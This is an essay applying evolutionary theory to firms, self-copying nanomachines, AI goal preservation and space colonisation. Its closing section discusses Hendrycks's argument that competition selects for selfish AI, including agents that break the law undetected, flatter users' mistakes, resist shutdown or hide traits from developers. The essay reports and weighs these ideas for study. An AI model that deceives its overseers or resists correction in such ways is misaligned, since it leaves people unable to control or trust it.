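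More spin-offs would not necessarily mean more evolution. Phillips points out that a population in which most new firms descend from existing ones should grow more uniform, as small animal populations do through inbreeding, which would improve inheritance but reduce the variation on which selection acts. The 19 offspring with several parents had more mixed inheritance, which seems to have made them more likely to fail. Their failure rate was about 2.4 times that of single-parent offspring, though with so few firms the evidence is only suggestive. Phillips also warns against generalising from these professional partnerships, none of which had more than 500 lawyers.

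### Whether markets favour the better firms

Even perfect inheritance would have little effect if better firms did not gain market share from worse ones. Economists test whether they do by splitting an industry's productivity growth into two parts. The within-firm part comes from changes in firms' own productivity, and the between-firm part comes from market share shifting towards more or less productive firms.

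In a hypothetical industry, two firms each employ half of the workers and produce 100 and 120 units per worker, so the average is 110. A year later, both produce two more units per worker and the more productive firm employs 55% of the workers, so the average is 113. Two of the three extra units come from improvements within the firms, and one comes from the shift of workers to the more productive firm.

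This split is a form of Price's equation. If each firm is treated as the parent of the same firm a year later, and its relative fitness is its new share divided by its old one, then the between-firm part is the covariance of fitness with productivity, and the within-firm part is the transmission term. When a firm's share and productivity both change, the product of the two changes could be counted in either part. Price's equation counts all of it as transmission, whereas many economists divide it equally between the two. The transmission term measured loss in the previous section's examples, but for firms it can be positive, because people improve a firm from one year to the next.

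Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the equal division to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means workers moved, on balance, to less productive firms. The figures for individual industries varied erratically. In textiles, shifts between firms contributed 57% of productivity growth in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries.

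Share of employment is an imperfect measure of a firm's success, because an efficient firm may grow without hiring, so the study also measured how well productivity predicted sales growth. Productivity accounted for 14–19% of the differences in growth, depending on the country. *Corporate performances and market selection*, an earlier comparison of French and Italian manufacturers by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, put the figure at only 3–5%, partly because its method ignored lasting differences in productivity between firms.

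Dosi and colleagues conclude that market selection is weak, but 14% would be very large in genetics. If half the members of a population carry a mutation that gives them 3% more offspring, the mutation explains only about 0.02% of the variation in offspring numbers, assuming that variation is as large as in the standard model. The mutation can still spread to everyone because its small advantage recurs in every generation.

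Their data are more damaging on this point. A firm that was 1% more productive in the current year grew about 0.2 percentage points faster, but a firm that was 1% more productive in the previous year grew about 0.2 points slower. A firm with a steady 1% lead therefore grew almost no faster than its rivals. Firms grew when their productivity had just risen, but the level of their productivity explained almost none of their growth. That falls well short of Yudkowsky's fourth condition, a lasting correlation between a characteristic and reproduction. Even the link with rising productivity may be partly an illusion, since a firm that sells more with the same staff looks more productive that year.

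These findings concern firms that stayed in the data. Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish a bankruptcy from a missing record, so they did not measure the effect of firms entering and leaving an industry. About half of new firms close within five years, and earlier studies found that this turnover has a small effect on productivity in the United States and Israel and a larger one in Canada. Selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. With bankruptcies included, selection could therefore be stronger than the shifts in market share suggest, especially among the young firms that the study mostly missed.

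### Business plans as the thing copied

A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* thought that Yudkowsky had picked the wrong unit of selection. In *The Origin of Wealth*, Eric Beinhocker argues that selection acts on business plans, by which he means a firm's general scheme for doing business and not just the document founders show investors. The commenter believed that business plans in this sense meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions.

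A business plan counts as a replicator. Its fitness is the number of firms that adopt it, and it can multiply without any firm reproducing. When one firm adopts a rival's method, Dosi and colleagues count the productivity gain as a change within the firm. If the method is the unit of selection, that adoption is reproduction and belongs in the covariance term. The large within-firm share could therefore include a good deal of selection among methods, which the figures cannot separate from improvements that people designed from scratch.

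Another commenter replied that business plans are copied imprecisely, because human concepts are fuzzy and differ from one mind to the next. This matters more for elaborate methods than for simple ones, so imitation can spread simple methods widely while losing elaborate ones. Any competitor can adopt a customary markup, which is a single number. A plan that works only if twenty practices fit together is harder to copy. An imitator that gets each practice right 90% of the time will reproduce the whole set in only 12% of attempts.

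Firms may also fail to imitate at all. When one commenter wrote that rivals are likely to copy a successful idea, another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical methods of quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted to them since the 1930s, even after the United States created a national award for quality in 1987. The first commenter then said only that firms could conceivably copy such ideas. Neither gave figures, but the example suggests that a useful idea is not guaranteed to be widely copied.

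Some of what firms pass on is copied exactly. A third commenter gave documents and computer programs as examples of what companies pass to one another, and argued that as these become more or less common, the population of corporations evolves in the ordinary biological sense. Someone replied that this was only microevolution and asked for a corporate counterpart to a new body plan. Both can be right, since changing how common existing items are requires much less than building a complex adaptation.

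A franchise chain probably comes closest to copying an entire business, because every outlet works from the same manual. But head office forbids most departures from it, so the outlets differ little in their methods, and improvements come mainly from the people who rewrite the manual.

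## Copying protected against errors: nanomachines and stored designs

A self-copying nanomachine with a digital blueprint would have nearly perfect heredity and almost no variation, like an extreme version of a franchise outlet that works from a manual it may not alter. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that engineers can design these machines so that copying errors almost never produce a different machine that works.

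In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) follow the biologist John Maynard Smith in calling replicators that multiply and breed true but never vary only "units of selection". If the population starts with two designs, one can displace the other, but a third never appears. Freitas and Merkle want designers to aim for replicators that never vary, but they see why some might not, since machines that can evolve may improve faster than machines that people have to plan.

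### Drexler and the Foresight guidelines

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised self-copying molecular machines in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Freitas and Merkle credit with the first discussion of safeguards for them. He later argued that such machines would be unlikely to evolve by accident. According to his summary, reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009), a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates significant, uncoordinated changes, one at a time, and remains competitive after each. Organisms often can, because if a bone grows longer, for example, the muscle and skin around it usually grow to fit. In a gearbox, however, a wheel with one extra tooth jams unless its neighbours change too. Drexler concluded, in a passage Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a self-replicating system from nanomachinery "does not entail building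 a system capable of evolution".

The Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, a reply to Drexler, points out that evolution happens in the genome, not the body. A rigid machine could still evolve if small changes to its blueprint led to other workable machines. If a blueprint describes every gearwheel separately, one error spoils the fit. But if the blueprint gives the tooth size once, and a program calculates all the wheels from that number, an error in the number changes all the wheels together and the gearbox may still turn.

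The mathematician John von Neumann wanted his theoretical self-copying machines to evolve greater complexity, so he recommended giving them a list of construction steps instead of a description of their parts. Freitas and Merkle prefer the description because they consider it safer. How brittle a machine is therefore depends partly on how engineers write its instructions, and encryption can make almost any instructions brittle.

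The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, drew up guidelines for molecular nanotechnology during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Version 3.7, from 2000, contains the rule that Yudkowsky cites. Under this rule, a self-replicating device that carries full instructions for building itself should store them in encrypted form, so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Other rules require replicated information to be free of errors, discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories, and forbid replicators that could multiply in a natural environment. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so the rule is untested.

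### How encryption makes an error fatal

A nanomachine could use encryption, which turns a text into random-looking bits that only someone with the right key can turn back.

1. The parent decrypts its blueprint and builds the child from the result.
2. It gives the child the key and an exact copy of the encrypted text.
3. One bit flips while the parent is copying that text. The child still works, because the parent built it from correct instructions.
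4. When the child decrypts its own copy in order to reproduce, it gets noise, and it cannot build anything.

An error in copying the stored design ends one line of descent and leaves no new variant for selection to act on. Faults in assembly don't matter much either, because a badly built machine still holds the original design and would build its own offspring from it.

The cipher has to make every bit of the decrypted blueprint depend on every bit of the encrypted one, so ordinary encryption would not be enough. Many common ciphers work on blocks of 128 bits, so a flipped bit may scramble one small part of the blueprint and leave most of it readable. In another widely used method, flipping one encrypted bit flips exactly one decrypted bit, which gives no protection.

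The parent also has to copy the encrypted text directly. If it decrypted the blueprint, made an error and re-encrypted the result, the child would decrypt the altered version perfectly. Some computer viruses do this on purpose. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that encrypted viruses usually mutate themselves after decryption and use the encryption to hide from antivirus programs.

None of this requires the key to be secret, and each machine must carry the key anyway. Secrecy matters for a separate Foresight rule, which recommends encryption to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation. Encryption interested the physicist Freeman Dyson most as a defence against hijacking. According to Freitas and Merkle, he wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from taking over their genes.

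### Whether a checksum would be enough

Another commenter asked why each machine needs full encryption, when a checksum would be quicker. A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer text. The machine recalculates it before reproducing and compares the result with a stored value. In the version that Freitas and Merkle describe, a machine that finds a mismatch stops construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They draw a rough parallel with the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, which can recognise and delete foreign genes in its chromosomes.

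A 128-bit checksum has 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible values. If the calculation spreads its results evenly over these values, a randomly corrupted blueprint has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of passing. Among 10^30 corrupted blueprints, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth, the chance that any would pass is about three in a billion. On these figures, a checksum seems to protect against random corruption as well as encryption does.

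The figures assume that the checker works. One commenter, replying to another, suggested that a machine with a corrupted checker might keep reproducing, whereas one with a corrupted decryption routine could not read its instructions. The other commenter had assumed that a parent able to build offspring must have passed its own check, but then realised that the parent's data could change afterwards.

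Suppose damage disables a machine's checker, and an error in its stored blueprint alters the instructions for building checkers. The machine then builds a child with a useless checker and passes on the altered blueprint. From then on, nothing in that lineage detects errors. If each fault has a one-in-a-billion chance, both occur together in only one of every 10^18 machines, but that is still about a trillion times among 10^30 machines. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the length of the checksum is a poor measure of the whole system's safety.

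With encryption, the second error would scramble the blueprint. To escape, a lineage would need both a readable blueprint and machinery that skips decryption, and neither is any use without the other. Drexler thought accidents would rarely produce such coordinated changes. Designers could also use both methods, so that an error would have to get past the checksum and still leave a usable blueprint.

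### Too many errors, and too few

Copying can also be too inaccurate for evolution. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genetic message can be before copying errors destroy it. Let u be the chance of an error in each letter and L the number of letters. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If the best message copies itself σ times as fast as its mutants, it survives only if

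σe^(−uL) > 1, or L < ln(σ)/u

This limit is called the error threshold. It applies the earlier rule about inheritance to a whole message, so the extra copies must outnumber the ones spoiled by errors. If the best message copies itself twice as fast as the rest, it can be at most about 69 letters long at an error rate of one in a hundred, and about 690 million letters long at one in a billion.

The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* gives an error rate of one in a billion per letter for bacteria. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, so it is far below the threshold. Yet about one copy in 200 still contains a new mutation, which means several million mutants per generation among a billion cells. The genome is therefore stable, but selection still has many variants to act on. Eigen's formula simplifies by treating all mutants as equally poor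 and ignoring mutations that restore the original, but the need for an intermediate error rate doesn't depend on these details.

Encryption keeps mutants from reproducing but does not lower the error rate. A blueprint of ten billion bits, copied with one error per billion bits, would contain ten errors on average. Only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect, and the machines would die out unless each made more than 22,000 offspring. To multiply, a population therefore also needs error correction, which stores extra information so that a machine can repair damaged bits. The National Academies left open what error rates and what kinds of correction self-replicating nanomachines would need.

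### Faults that copy themselves

Some variation could bypass the blueprint. Yudkowsky calls this kind of variation a "prion", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Suppose a robot arm leaves one carbon atom out of a new arm, and the missing atom causes the new arm to build others with the same defect. The fault would pass from parent to child even though the blueprint contained no error. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote, called this "physical mutation".

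Yudkowsky replies that such faults would hardly affect reproduction. In his example, a normal machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a machine with a helpful prion takes 999.99999 seconds because it needs one atom fewer. The ratio of prion machines to normal ones then takes about 100 million generations to double. The population would have to keep doubling for more than 3,000 years, and there is nowhere near enough matter for that.

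The example favors his argument, because an assembly fault could save more than one atom. A fault that left out a slow inspection step might cut copying time by 10%, and the ratio would then double in about nine generations. If that step caught assembly faults, losing it would also let other faults through. Yudkowsky gives no reason why such large savings are impossible, although most faults that big would presumably break the machine.

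Yudkowsky's case is stronger against complex adaptations. A digital blueprint can take an astronomical number of forms, but perhaps only a few assembly faults can reproduce themselves. Twelve such faults, each either present or absent, would allow 4,096 combinations. Choosing the best combination amounts to 12 bits of selection, whereas he estimates that complex features take hundreds. How many faults can reproduce themselves in a given design is an engineering question, and Yudkowsky had already suggested, in remarks that Freitas and Merkle quote, that engineers look for such faults and audit designs for viable mutations.

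*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) recommends a different design, the "broadcast architecture", in which a central transmitter sends encrypted instructions to machines that store none. Copies then resemble the machines that built them mainly because both follow the same transmission. Since the machines store no instructions, they cannot pass on altered ones, and only physical faults could still be hereditary. Jacobstein also thought manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, since people could combine specialised nanoscale tools into factories as large as the work required.

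Exchanging information could give machines another way to evolve. One commenter worried less about nanomachines' hardware than about their software, in which a virus could spread quickly and mutate. Protecting the blueprint does not stop a program from copying itself through the machines' communications. Freitas and Merkle recommend making different kinds of replicator unable to exchange genetic information, and in 1989 Merkle had advised against giving artificial replicators any equivalent of sex.

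### The price of protection, and people who won't pay it

A commenter who expected nanomachines to evolve anyway called encryption "a substantial competitive handicap". An encrypted machine has to keep decrypting its instructions, and its descendants cannot adapt when a new threat appears or the environment changes. Decryption may be a minor handicap, because a machine that needs its blueprint only to reproduce could decrypt it once per copy, whereas a cell reads its genes throughout its life. The inability to adapt is unavoidable, because the encryption is meant to keep descendants from changing.

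The handicap matters only if protected machines compete with unprotected ones, and copying errors almost never produce an unprotected machine. Another commenter saw protecting all the machines as a chance to avoid the arms race among living things, in which organisms spend much of their energy on not being killed. But someone might deliberately remove the encryption to save resources, or to make a weapon that adapts to countermeasures. The unprotected type could then win by one-step selection, even if it had never evolved.

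The guidelines offer limited protection against this. In the 2000 version, the Foresight Institute warned that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein conceded that most embedded controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He suggested defensive machines that would act like an immune system, and thought attackers and defenders might respond to each other like predators and prey. Designers would supply the variation in that contest, so perfect copying would not slow it.

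Law-abiding designers will also want to improve their machines. Error correction rules out changes that nobody chose, but it faithfully copies whatever version someone installs, including a bad one. A population of these machines could therefore change completely with every release while its mutation rate stayed at zero. In Yudkowsky's terms, human intelligence would supply the complex "mutations", as it does in corporations.

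Later engineers have combined these safeguards. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes error detection and correction for self-replicating machines on the Moon, along with two "kill switches" that cut off materials the machines need. Earth would control supplies of sodium and chlorine, and a base at the lunar south pole would control certain metals from asteroids. The machines' neural networks would have fixed weights to prevent them from learning new behaviour, since even a perfectly copied machine can come to behave differently from its parent if it learns.

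### Preserving an AI system's goals

Yudkowsky's essay applies this reasoning to nanomachines and not to AI, but AI weights are also digital and people can protect them the same way. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could let institutions preserve their goals for extremely long periods. An institution could store a detailed digital record of its values, repair random damage with error correction, and keep copies in many places in case of local disasters. They think errors would be very unlikely even over millions or billions of years. Such an institution could still fail, but only through a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by someone intelligent.

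Arithmetic supports the claim about storage. Suppose an AI model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and every stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. An operator keeps eleven copies, and once a day a program compares them and restores each bit to the majority value. A bit goes permanently wrong only if at least six of its eleven copies flip on the same day. The chance of one such error in a billion years is about three in a billion. With three copies, about 48 bits would go wrong every day.

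The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Storing them far apart helps protect them from fires and earthquakes, but not from a flaw in the program that compares them, which could overwrite all eleven with the same mistake. This is the same problem as the corrupted checker, although an operator who is watching could notice the mistake and restore a backup.

A more serious objection is that preserving a file may not preserve the goals of the system that runs from it. Protecting the file would be enough if an AI system kept its goals in a separate file and nothing it learned could affect how it interpreted them, but developers cannot identify a separate set of weights that contains the goals of today's models. Even with fixed weights, a system may act differently in situations its training did not cover, and retraining changes the weights.

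In an exchange on *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant suggested that an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe. The reply was that this attributed "a magical quality" to error correction by extending it to every level of a system's operation. The objection has merit because error correction needs a reference. Other copies supply the correct value of a damaged bit, but when a system meets a situation its designers never considered, there may be no stored answer to compare its decision with. An institution could keep an unmodified copy of the original system to judge such decisions, but that copy might be just as unprepared.

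Preventing such changes could also have drawbacks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the extreme measure of stopping all reasoning that might plausibly cause values to drift, even if that halts progress in philosophy. But new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. An institution that refused to think about them might fall behind less rigid competitors, much as an encrypted nanomachine could lose to one that adapts. The danger would be smaller for an institution that already dominated the world and had no serious competitors.

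Their argument is about what a determined institution could achieve, not whether most owners of AI systems will want their systems to stay the same. Faithful storage also preserves the differences between systems. If ten developers each preserved a different AI system perfectly, copying would introduce no new variation, but customers could still choose among the ten.

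## How many generations pass, and what one round of selection can do

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that self-copying nanomachines would evolve very little even if the safeguards against copying errors failed and the machines varied, because they would use up their raw material within a small number of generations.

### Turnover and the resource limit

Turnover is the share of a population that new members replace in a given time. A population can grow without turnover while there are unused resources to support new members. Once all the resources are in use, a new member can appear only if an existing one dies and frees some. When Metzger cited limited resources as a cause of selection, Yudkowsky replied that evolution also needs "the frequently iterated death of a substantial fraction of the population".

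In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, researchers move a hundredth of each population of *E. coli* to fresh broth every day and discard nearly all the rest. Without these transfers, the bacteria would have stopped growing on the first day. After each transfer, the population grows back a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. At that pace, the 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example of a spreading mutation take about four months.

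A planet has room for surprisingly few more doublings than a flask. If one machine had a mass of 10^-15 kilograms, about the same as a bacterium, and no machine ever died, its descendants would match the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms after about 132 doublings. The whole solar system would allow about 150, and all the ordinary matter in the visible universe about 226. After 768 doublings there would be some 10^231 machines, far more than that matter could supply. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, the rate in Yudkowsky's example, 132 doublings would take a day and a half, although energy shortages and the need to move material would slow real machines down.

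Selection can do little in that time. After 20 doublings there are about a million machines, so a mutant that appears then makes up a millionth of the population. With a 3% advantage in each of the remaining 112 doublings, its share grows to about 27 in a million. Yudkowsky's machine with a self-copying assembly fault has a far smaller advantage, because the fault saves only a hundred-thousandth of a second per copy. If half of the machines had this fault at the start, 50.00002% would have it at the end.

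If the mutant had a much larger advantage and copied itself 20% faster than the rest, it would make up about four-fifths of the population by the time the Earth's material ran out. But a second improvement that depended on the first would then have no time to spread.

After growth stops, the number of further generations depends on how long the machines last. Yudkowsky counts generations by adding up, over time, the share of the population that is newly made. He expects diamond machines to need partial rebuilding only after an asteroid strike, so that less than 1.0 generations might pass before the Sun died. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so this means replacing fewer than one machine in five billion each year. Such durability would be hard to achieve, since radiation alone would break some machines. If the average machine lasted a century before others replaced it, fifty million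 generations would fit into the same period. A variant that could take its neighbours apart for raw material would also restore turnover at once, though the stability of diamond would make this harder.

The figure of 132 also holds only if new machines can always reach fresh material. If machines build their offspring nearby, only those at the edge of the colony have room to reproduce, and the lines of descent that travel furthest take many more generations. The opposite side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away along the surface. A line that reached it would be about 768 generations long if each generation moved 26 kilometres before building the next, and 20 million generations long if each moved one metre. Machines that spread in short steps could therefore evolve far more than Yudkowsky allows, provided that their copies varied. However, the one-metre machines would need more than 600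 years for the journey, which would give people time to respond.

Corporations die regularly, and each failure frees staff and customers for other firms, but their generations are long. Yudkowsky writes that even if corporations copied themselves with digital accuracy, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA World", a hypothetical early stage of life in which RNA served as both gene and enzyme. The Silicon Valley law firms that Phillips followed failed at a rate of about 8% a year, so a full generation of turnover took 12 or 13 years, if new firms replaced the failures. At that rate, four centuries would contain about 32 generations, more than Yudkowsky's ten. Even a trait with a 50% advantage would need about 57 generations to spread from one firm to 100,000. Hendrycks expects AI systems to have shorter generations, which would reduce the number of years needed but not the number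 of generations.

### A machine that does not switch off

Nanomachines would run out of material before they could evolve new complex parts, but they could still complete the 132 doublings. Yudkowsky finds it frightening that such machines could consume the whole Earth and then never become anything more interesting.

A commenter on his essay argued that selection could also cause a disaster of this kind. Nanomachines might be built to copy themselves until a separate circuit switches the copying off. If an error in one machine's instructions left its offspring without a working circuit, they would go on doubling after the others stopped. Forty doublings would turn one machine into a trillion. With the figures used above, this would take 11 hours, and the machines would together weigh about a gram. Another 92 doublings would bring them to the mass of the Earth.

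The mutant needs few generations to outnumber the normal machines because its advantage is so large. Once the normal machines have stopped copying themselves, the mutants double each round while the number of normal machines stays the same, an advantage of 100% per round. A single mutant's descendants therefore outnumber a thousand normal machines after ten doublings.

Yudkowsky's seven conditions do not exclude this, because they concern complex adaptations and the mutant has only lost a part. A single accident can cause that loss, since there are far more ways to break a circuit than to build one. The mutant also does not need the long-range fidelity that the fifth condition requires. Its defect has to persist for forty rounds of copying, not millions, and occasional failures hardly matter. If 1% of the copies did not work at all, forty rounds would still produce about 900 billion machines.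 No machine has to die to make room for them until the material runs out.

Runaway copying still requires some heredity, which gives designers a defence. Suppose that all the circuits respond to a common stop signal, and that an assembly fault disables the circuit in one machine while encryption keeps its stored instructions intact. That machine never stops, but its offspring have working circuits and do stop. In 11 hours, this produces 40 copies instead of a trillion. Designers can also allow a machine to copy itself only while it receives instructions from outside, as the broadcast architecture does. A broken part is then more likely to stop the copying than to prolong it.

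The commenter's example therefore depends on careless engineering, which the commenter acknowledged by describing the machines as "built unwisely". It still shows that a population can be unsafe even if it cannot evolve anything complex.

### Colonists at the frontier

The same commenter gave a second example, from a model of interstellar colonisation in which selection changes the colonists without making them more complex. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes colonists who launch "seeds" towards "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands successfully founds a colony, which grows on the local resources and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive takes it. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own.

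In an example with invented numbers, a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and grows tenfold every 33 years. Seeds travel at half the speed of light to the next oasis, 10 light years away, and one in a hundred survives. Patient colonists wait 100 years, launch 1,000 seeds and found ten colonies. Hasty colonists launch 100 seeds after 67 years and found only one. But with the 20-year flight included, the hasty colonists advance 10 light years every 87 years, compared with every 120 years for the patient ones. After 10,000 years, the hasty colonists are more than 300 light years ahead.

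Hanson derives a general rule from this kind of trade-off. Let G be the average number of new colonies each colony at the front founds. If G is above 1, some colonists can give up some of that growth to leave earlier or fly further, and they will pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that keeps G at 1, which means that, on average, only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to found another colony.

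Turnover is high at the frontier, unlike on a planet full of durable machines, because fresh resources keep coming within reach and most seeds die on the way. Selection also strongly favors tough seeds. If the danger per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger raises the chance of survival to one in a million, because the new chance is the square root of the old one. Such a seed would be worth up to a million times as much to colonists at the frontier.

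Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind the front but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing and that colonists choose their strategies intelligently, so selection produces nothing new and only determines whose preferences prevail. A preference for speed could start out very rare and still come to dominate the front.

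Selection does need some variation to act on. When a correspondent suggested in 1998 that mutations would turn some of the pioneers into squatters who stayed put, Hanson found this plausible but replied that it was unclear how much such colonists would mutate. If they all came from one place with identical, perfectly preserved values, there would be nothing to select. A disagreement among the first colonists would be enough to start selection.

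The number of generations also depends on the distance between stops, as it did for nanomachines crossing the Earth. According to *Space races*, a paper on how to settle the universe quickly, settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so evolutionary pressures have many generations to act, whereas long-distance colonisation involves few. Probes that travelled 10 light years per generation would take 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, while probes that flew directly from home to their final targets would need only one. A single generation would leave almost no opportunity for new mutants, but if several kinds of probe set out together, the fastest would still arrive first.

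### Whether coordination could stop it

Hanson's colonists race because nobody can make them stop. In a later paper on the same subject, Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but at larger scales they compete with little coordination, so biologists can use selection to predict their behaviour.

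In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that unrestrained competition among future minds could eliminate everything people value, such as enjoyment and perhaps consciousness, while still producing complex and intelligent organisation. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of beings were fittest. He used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

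Price's equation shows how such a policy could work. If one type leaves 3% more copies than another, a tax or restriction that reduces its copies by about 2.9% makes the two equally fit. The covariance is then zero and selection stops, even though both types still exist. A modest intervention can cancel a small advantage like this one, but the authorities would have to destroy half of the mutant nanomachines that lack a shut-off circuit every 1,000 seconds to stop their numbers from growing.

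Coordination also has to start early. Hanson explained on a mailing list in March 1998 that colonists in his model already move at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. His correspondent Wei Dai concluded that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. But enforcement takes resources, so colonists who neglected it could move faster than those who did it. Selection would then favour the colonists who neglected it, unless the enforcers had values that neither they nor their descendants could change.

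Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, therefore works best if it also preserves its goals faithfully, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But this preservation makes a singleton more dangerous if its goals are bad, because it would keep them and would have no rivals to outcompete it when it made a mistake.

### When someone designs the variants

One round of selection can make a rare type common, but it cannot build a complex type that does not yet exist. Ten rounds of choosing the best of a thousand designs amount to about a hundred bits of selection, fewer than Yudkowsky thinks a complex feature needs.

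An intelligent designer can introduce a complex variant all at once. Its parts don't have to evolve one at a time, so the number of generations doesn't limit how complex the winning variant can be. Designers can also study the winning version and base the next one on it, so improvements accumulate over a handful of rounds.

This makes Yudkowsky's calculations less reassuring, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. An engineer could build nanomachines with a way to take each other apart, which they would never evolve in 132 doublings, and could leave out the shut-off circuit. The new machines could then displace the others in a single round of selection, without any prior evolution.

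## The argument that competition will select for selfish AI systems

AI developers already design variants and let customers choose among them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will favour selfish systems even if nobody sets out to build one. His two main claims are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

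Hendrycks illustrates this with an imagined near future in which companies give agents goals, such as designing a car, and side-constraints, which limit how the agents may pursue those goals. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law undetected, so it does better whenever that would help it reach its goal. As months pass without visible mistakes, companies stop checking their agents' work, and those with weaker agents copy the stronger ones.

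### Variation, retention and fitness

To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness.

He expects AI systems to vary because individuals, companies and armies want different things and can adapt a general model to their own needs. He adds that groups of specialised agents can outperform uniform groups, and that combining several different systems usually gives more accurate predictions than using one. These are good reasons to expect many kinds of AI system. But agents with different jobs could run on the same weights and share the same tendency to deceive, so the systems may not differ much in the traits that worry him.

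For retention, he requires only that each version be somewhat similar to the one before. Copying, fine-tuning and imitation all achieve this. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse successful designs, data and training environments. He argues that rapid progress doesn't undermine retention, because successive versions still resemble each other. That satisfies Lewontin's condition, but the resemblance can fade within a few generations, as it may between corporations and their spin-offs. The argument therefore depends on how much models inherit, which researchers have begun to measure.

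In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions more strictly. The trait must help cause the difference in propagation, and retention must be free of "developmental bias", a consistent push in one direction as traits pass from one version to the next. Developers create such a bias when they train unwanted behaviour out of a model. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer who removed a selfish trait from one descendant in ten would eventually eliminate it unless its advantage exceeded 11%. This works only if the developer can detect the trait, and Hendrycks expects some selfish systems to hide it.

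In his account, an AI system's fitness is how much it propagates. Systems can spread because they are useful or merely because they seem useful. When people reward the answers they believe to be correct, training can teach a model to confirm their mistakes. Among otherwise equal systems, those that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

Hendrycks takes some of his historical evidence from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned by playing against itself and could master other games too, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Hendrycks concludes that competition for performance has eroded transparency and control. This history supports the claim that developers are willing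 to give up transparency and control for performance, but it is weak evidence for cumulative selection. Researchers replaced Deep Blue's method with a different one instead of modifying a copy of the program, which is closer to one-step selection among human inventions.

### What he means by selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". Selfishness in this sense requires no intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both the ant and the fluke. This behaviour spreads the fluke's genes at the ant's expense.

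His examples for AI are mostly less dramatic. An AI system is selfish in this sense if it helps people develop models that perform better but are harder to interpret, which reduces human oversight. A system is also selfish if it helps build infrastructure that eventually only AI can operate, or if it spreads by putting people out of work. Chatbots that plead with users not to turn them off count too, whether or not they feel anything. So do AI systems that help each other but not humans, because Hendrycks views selfishness in terms of information. Similarly, a worker bee that dies defending its hive protects relatives that carry the same genes.

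This broad definition of selfishness makes Hendrycks's second claim easier to defend but less alarming. The power loom would count as selfish, since it spread at the expense of hand weavers. Evidence that competition favours labour-saving or hard-to-interpret systems does not show that it favours systems that deceive their owners and resist shutdown. Hendrycks connects these traits through a feedback loop, in which people's dependence on AI weakens their control over it, and weaker control lets worse traits spread. This is plausible, but he would need to show that people would not react before they had lost much of their control.

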